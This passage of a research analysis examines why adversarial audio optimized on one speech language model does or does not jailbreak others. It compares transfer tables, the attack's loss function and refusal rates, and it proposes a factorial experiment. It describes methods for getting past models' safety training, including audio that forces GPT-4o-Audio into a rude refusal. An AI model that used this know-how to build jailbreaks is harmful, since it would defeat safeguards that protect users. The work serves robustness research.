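Differences in loudness complicate the comparison. Perturbations from the Flan-T5 models had on average 2.5 to 4 times the energy of those from the Mistral models. On the Flan-T5 targets, the same-backbone audio was also louder, so either property could explain its lead. On the Mistral targets, the same-backbone audio came first despite being quieter, so loudness is less likely to explain the result. But this evidence is weaker, because the lead over the best Flan-T5 surrogate was at most five recordings.

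A shared backbone also doesn't predict which targets a surrogate's audio will jailbreak most often. Audio from the Flan-T5 models jailbroke the Mistral targets 12.6% of the time on average, but jailbroke the other Flan-T5 model only 4.9% of the time.

SpeechGuard has no comparable test of the encoder. Its only target with a different encoder, SpeechGPT, also differs in its backbone and safety training.

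### One type of encoder in four public models

A shared encoder does not guarantee transfer, since most perturbations in the test by Wang and colleagues were less effective on other models with the same type of encoder. The perturbations act directly on the spectrogram, so every encoder received the same input. If the encoder weights are identical, the adapters receive identical vectors, and the drop in success must come from the adapters or backbones. If developers trained their copies of the encoder further, the drop could begin in the encoder. Comparing the four encoders' outputs for one perturbed spectrogram would show which case applies.

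The attack's objective may have made the shared encoder less useful than it could be. Besides rewarding the affirmative opening, the objective penalizes changes to a summary of the encoder's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{opening}} + \lambda\,\lVert e(S+\delta) - e(S)\rVert_2^2$$

Here *S* is the spectrogram, *e* is the summary vector from the encoder's last layer, and *λ* is the penalty's weight. Wang and colleagues added the penalty so that the model would still understand the request. It discourages perturbations that work by greatly changing the encoder's output, which may be the ones most likely to transfer through a shared encoder. Dropping the penalty raised the white-box rate on Qwen2-Audio only from 92.31% to 94.23%, but how dropping it affects transfer is unknown.

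The perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni was the exception, succeeding about 70% of the time on both LLaMA-Omni2 and MERaLiON-2. MERaLiON-2 has about 3 billion more parameters than Qwen2.5-Omni. Since their encoders are of the same type, most of that difference is probably in the backbone, so the transfer did not require an identical backbone. LLaMA-Omni2 is the same size as Qwen2.5-Omni and could have a more closely related backbone, but the success rate on it was almost the same as on MERaLiON-2.

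A common developer does not explain these two successes either. Qwen2-Audio has the same developer and type of encoder as Qwen2.5-Omni, but Wang and colleagues do not list it among the targets to which the perturbation transferred strongly.

### Ten public models

Chen and colleagues optimized audio on each of eight models with continuous input and played it to the other seven and to two models with discrete tokens, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded, with surrogates across the top and white-box rates for sample-specific perturbations in parentheses. The team started with 50 requests and dropped those that succeeded on the target without an attack. The number left for each target is inferred from the published percentages, and a few rates fit a slightly different number.

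| Target | Requests left | SALMONN | Qwen-Audio | BLSP | Mini-Omni2 | LLaMA-Omni | LLaSM | Mini-Omni | Qwen2-Audio | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 3 | (100.0) | 36.7 | – | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen-Audio | 8 | 22.5 | (82.5) | 8.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| BLSP | 13 | 53.9 | 30.8 | (69.2) | 23.1 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 46.2 | 37.4 |
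| Mini-Omni2 | 23 | 3.9 | 11.8 | 2.2 | (48.7) | 9.1 | 3.9 | 22.6 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| ICHIGO | 27 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 28 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 25.0 | (53.6) | 28.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 20.4 |
| LLaSM | 39 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | (85.8) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Mini-Omni | 40 | 12.5 | 17.3 | 11.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 | 15.8 | (40.3) | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| SpeechGPT | 44 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
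| Qwen2-Audio | 50 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | (83.6) | 0.5 |

Differences between the targets' averages account for 76% of the variation among the 71 transfer rates, compared with about 6% for differences between the surrogates' averages. The best surrogate, SALMONN, did less than 4 percentage points better than the average surrogate on the same targets.

A shared encoder or backbone cannot by itself explain why transfer between two models differs by direction, because the models share it whichever one is the surrogate. The measured rates in the two directions are often far apart. Audio optimized on Qwen2-Audio jailbroke LLaMA-Omni 14.3% of the time, while audio optimized on LLaMA-Omni never jailbroke Qwen2-Audio. Among the 27 pairs with a rate in each direction, 61% of the variation in rates is between the two directions of the same pair. Shared parts could therefore explain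 at most 39% of the variation by themselves, even if every model's encoder, adapter and backbone were known.

A shared encoder or backbone could still affect how well different surrogates transfer to the same target. Sorting the whole table by encoder and backbone would require knowing the exact parts of all ten models, but two pairs from the same developer and two pairs with a Llama backbone allow a partial sorting. The last column gives the average for all other surrogates on the same target.

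| Surrogate and target | What they share | Transfer rate | Other surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni to Mini-Omni2 | Developer and model series | 22.6% | 5.9% |
| Mini-Omni2 to Mini-Omni | Developer and model series | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen-Audio to Qwen2-Audio | Developer and model series | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio to Qwen-Audio | Developer and model series | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni to ICHIGO | Llama family of backbones | 37.0% | 22.2% |
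| LLaMA-Omni to SpeechGPT | Llama family of backbones | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2 were each other's most effective surrogate. The evidence is stronger with Mini-Omni2 as the target. Audio from Mini-Omni succeeded almost twice as often as audio from the next best surrogate, and it also led in the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten trials, at 47.8% against 35.9%. With Mini-Omni as the target, Mini-Omni2's lead depends on the measure, because Qwen-Audio was slightly ahead by share of requests, at 57.5% against 55.0%.

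Any given pair of models would be each other's best surrogate by chance about once in 49 times. With 28 possible pairs, at least one such match is not surprising. Qwen-Audio and SALMONN, which come from different developers, were a second match, though with only 8 and 3 requests left to test. The Mini-Omni result is more persuasive because one could have predicted it from the names. But on the same basis one would have predicted strong transfer between the two Qwen models, where there was none in one direction and an average amount in the other.

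Even if the Mini-Omni result is real, it cannot show which shared part matters, because successive versions of a model can have the same encoder, backbone, adapter design and training data.

Audio optimized on LLaMA-Omni jailbroke ICHIGO on 10 of 27 requests, one more than audio optimized on Qwen-Audio. For ICHIGO, BLSP and LLaMA-Omni as targets, the rates per trial and per request are equal for every surrogate, so these targets apparently gave the same result in all ten trials of each request. The repetitions therefore add no information, and each rate for BLSP rests on 13 yes-or-no results.

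With so few results, success rates would differ between surrogates even if all surrogates were equally good. If every request to a given target had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points on BLSP and 8 on both ICHIGO and LLaMA-Omni. The observed standard deviations are 11, 8 and 7 points, so the spread on these three targets gives no sign that the surrogate mattered. There could still be small effects, because every surrogate faced the same requests and some requests are easier than others, which would make the expected spread smaller than this calculation suggests.

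### How readily the target refuses

The number of requests left for a target, after removing those it answered without an attack, is a rough measure of its resistance to plain speech. SALMONN answered 47 of the 50 requests without an attack, while Qwen2-Audio answered none by this count. Transferred audio tended to succeed less often on targets with more requests left (rank correlation −0.58), but with only ten targets this could be chance. Mini-Omni is an exception, since it resisted 40 plain requests but transferred audio still succeeded 14.7% of the time.

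An independent measurement by Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) supports the trend. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, they played 2,497 explicit harmful questions to several public models without optimizing the audio. They counted an answer as a jailbreak if Llama Guard 3 flagged it and it was longer than 50 words.

| Model | Plain questions answered harmfully | Average rate of transfer to it (Chen and colleagues) |
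|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | 37.4% |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | 0.5% |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | 2.5% |

Because of the exclusions, the same successes cannot appear in both columns. Targets that readily answer plain harmful questions may refuse the remaining ones only weakly, so almost any disturbance could be enough to make them answer. The test by Cheng and colleagues supports this for SALMONN-7B, where background machine noise raised the rate by 20.3 percentage points. On BLSP, the noise raised the rate by only 0.7 points. The BLSP figure is a net change, so failures on some questions could have cancelled out new successes on others. Chen and colleagues did not include random noise in their transfer table, so some of the highest rates may have little to do with the surrogate's gradients.

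A model that is easy to attack directly can still resist transferred audio. White-box attacks succeeded more than 83% of the time on LLaSM and Qwen2-Audio, but both were among the three hardest targets to reach by transfer. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio differs from the other models because its training data is private. That could explain why it resists audio optimized on the other models, but audio optimized on Qwen2-Audio transferred to them about as well as average, which is harder to explain if Qwen2-Audio is unusual.

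The closed model GPT-4o-Audio provides another test of whether refusal affects transfer. Chen and colleagues optimized audio on each of the eight open models to obtain answers to harmful requests, but none of it worked on GPT-4o-Audio. They then used the same surrogates to make audio that is played after an innocent user's question to force a fixed, rude refusal to answer. This worked on GPT-4o-Audio at least once in ten trials for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on the surrogate. The target's encoder and backbone were the same in both tests, so they cannot explain the difference. Safety training discourages harmful answers but does little to prevent a rude refusal. However, the added audio also contains a spoken instruction to give that refusal, and GPT-4o-Audio may sometimes have simply followed it.

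Cheng and colleagues also looked for where in a model resistance to altered sound arises. They plotted the internal vectors of Qwen2-Audio, MiniCPM-o-2.6 and SALMONN-7B for recordings with various edits, such as noise or a change of speed. In all three encoders, the vectors grouped by type of edit. In Qwen2-Audio, whose jailbreak rate the edits rarely raised, the vectors grouped by the content of the question instead by the eighth layer of the backbone, and the edited and plain versions ended up close together. The more vulnerable models processed the edits differently in their later layers. This suggests that two models can encode a sound similarly and still respond to it differently. However, the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and none of the edits was an optimized perturbation.

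### An experiment that would separate the parts

Every existing comparison changes several things at once. A factorial experiment would build models from every combination of two encoders and two backbones, training each combination twice with different starting values for the adapter. All eight models would learn to refuse from the same data. For any target, one of the other seven models would share both its encoder and its backbone, two would share only the encoder, two only the backbone, and two neither.

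Researchers would optimize audio on every model and play it to the other seven, giving 56 directed transfers. They could then estimate the contribution of each part with a logistic model:

$$\log\frac{p_{st}}{1-p_{st}} = \alpha_t + \beta_s + \gamma_E\,E_{st} + \gamma_B\,B_{st} + \gamma_{EB}\,E_{st}B_{st}$$

*p* is the chance that audio from surrogate *s* jailbreaks target *t*. *E* is 1 if the two models share an encoder and 0 otherwise, and *B* is defined the same way for the backbone. The terms *α* and *β* account for how susceptible each target is and how effective each surrogate is, so that an easy target does not make the parts it shares look important. The last term measures whether sharing both parts helps more than the sum of the two separate effects. In the image experiments described earlier, training the connector differently could stop transfer completely, so pairs that differ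 only in their adapters would be especially informative.

The encoders should stay frozen in the main experiment. A second version that trains each model's copy further would show how quickly a shared encoder loses any advantage. To test the effect of common training, the team could repeat the experiment but train half of the models on a different set of refusal examples.

Stopping at the first success produces louder audio on some surrogates than on others, so perturbation strength needs separate control. The team could optimize until every surrogate assigns the same probability to the affirmative opening, and repeat the test at several fixed loudness levels. They would also play each target the plain recordings and equally loud random noise, each as many times as the optimized audio.

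The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones to detect a modest effect. In SpeechGuard, audio succeeded 10.3% of the time between models with the same backbone and 6.9% between models with different ones. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes roughly 1,100 independent attempts in each group. With 180 requests, the size of the SpeechGuard question set, even the smallest group in the eight-model design would have 1,440 attempts, though they would not be fully independent because the same requests recur across pairs. The design has only two encoders and two backbones, so a general claim about either part would require repeating the experiment with others, no matter how many requests were used.
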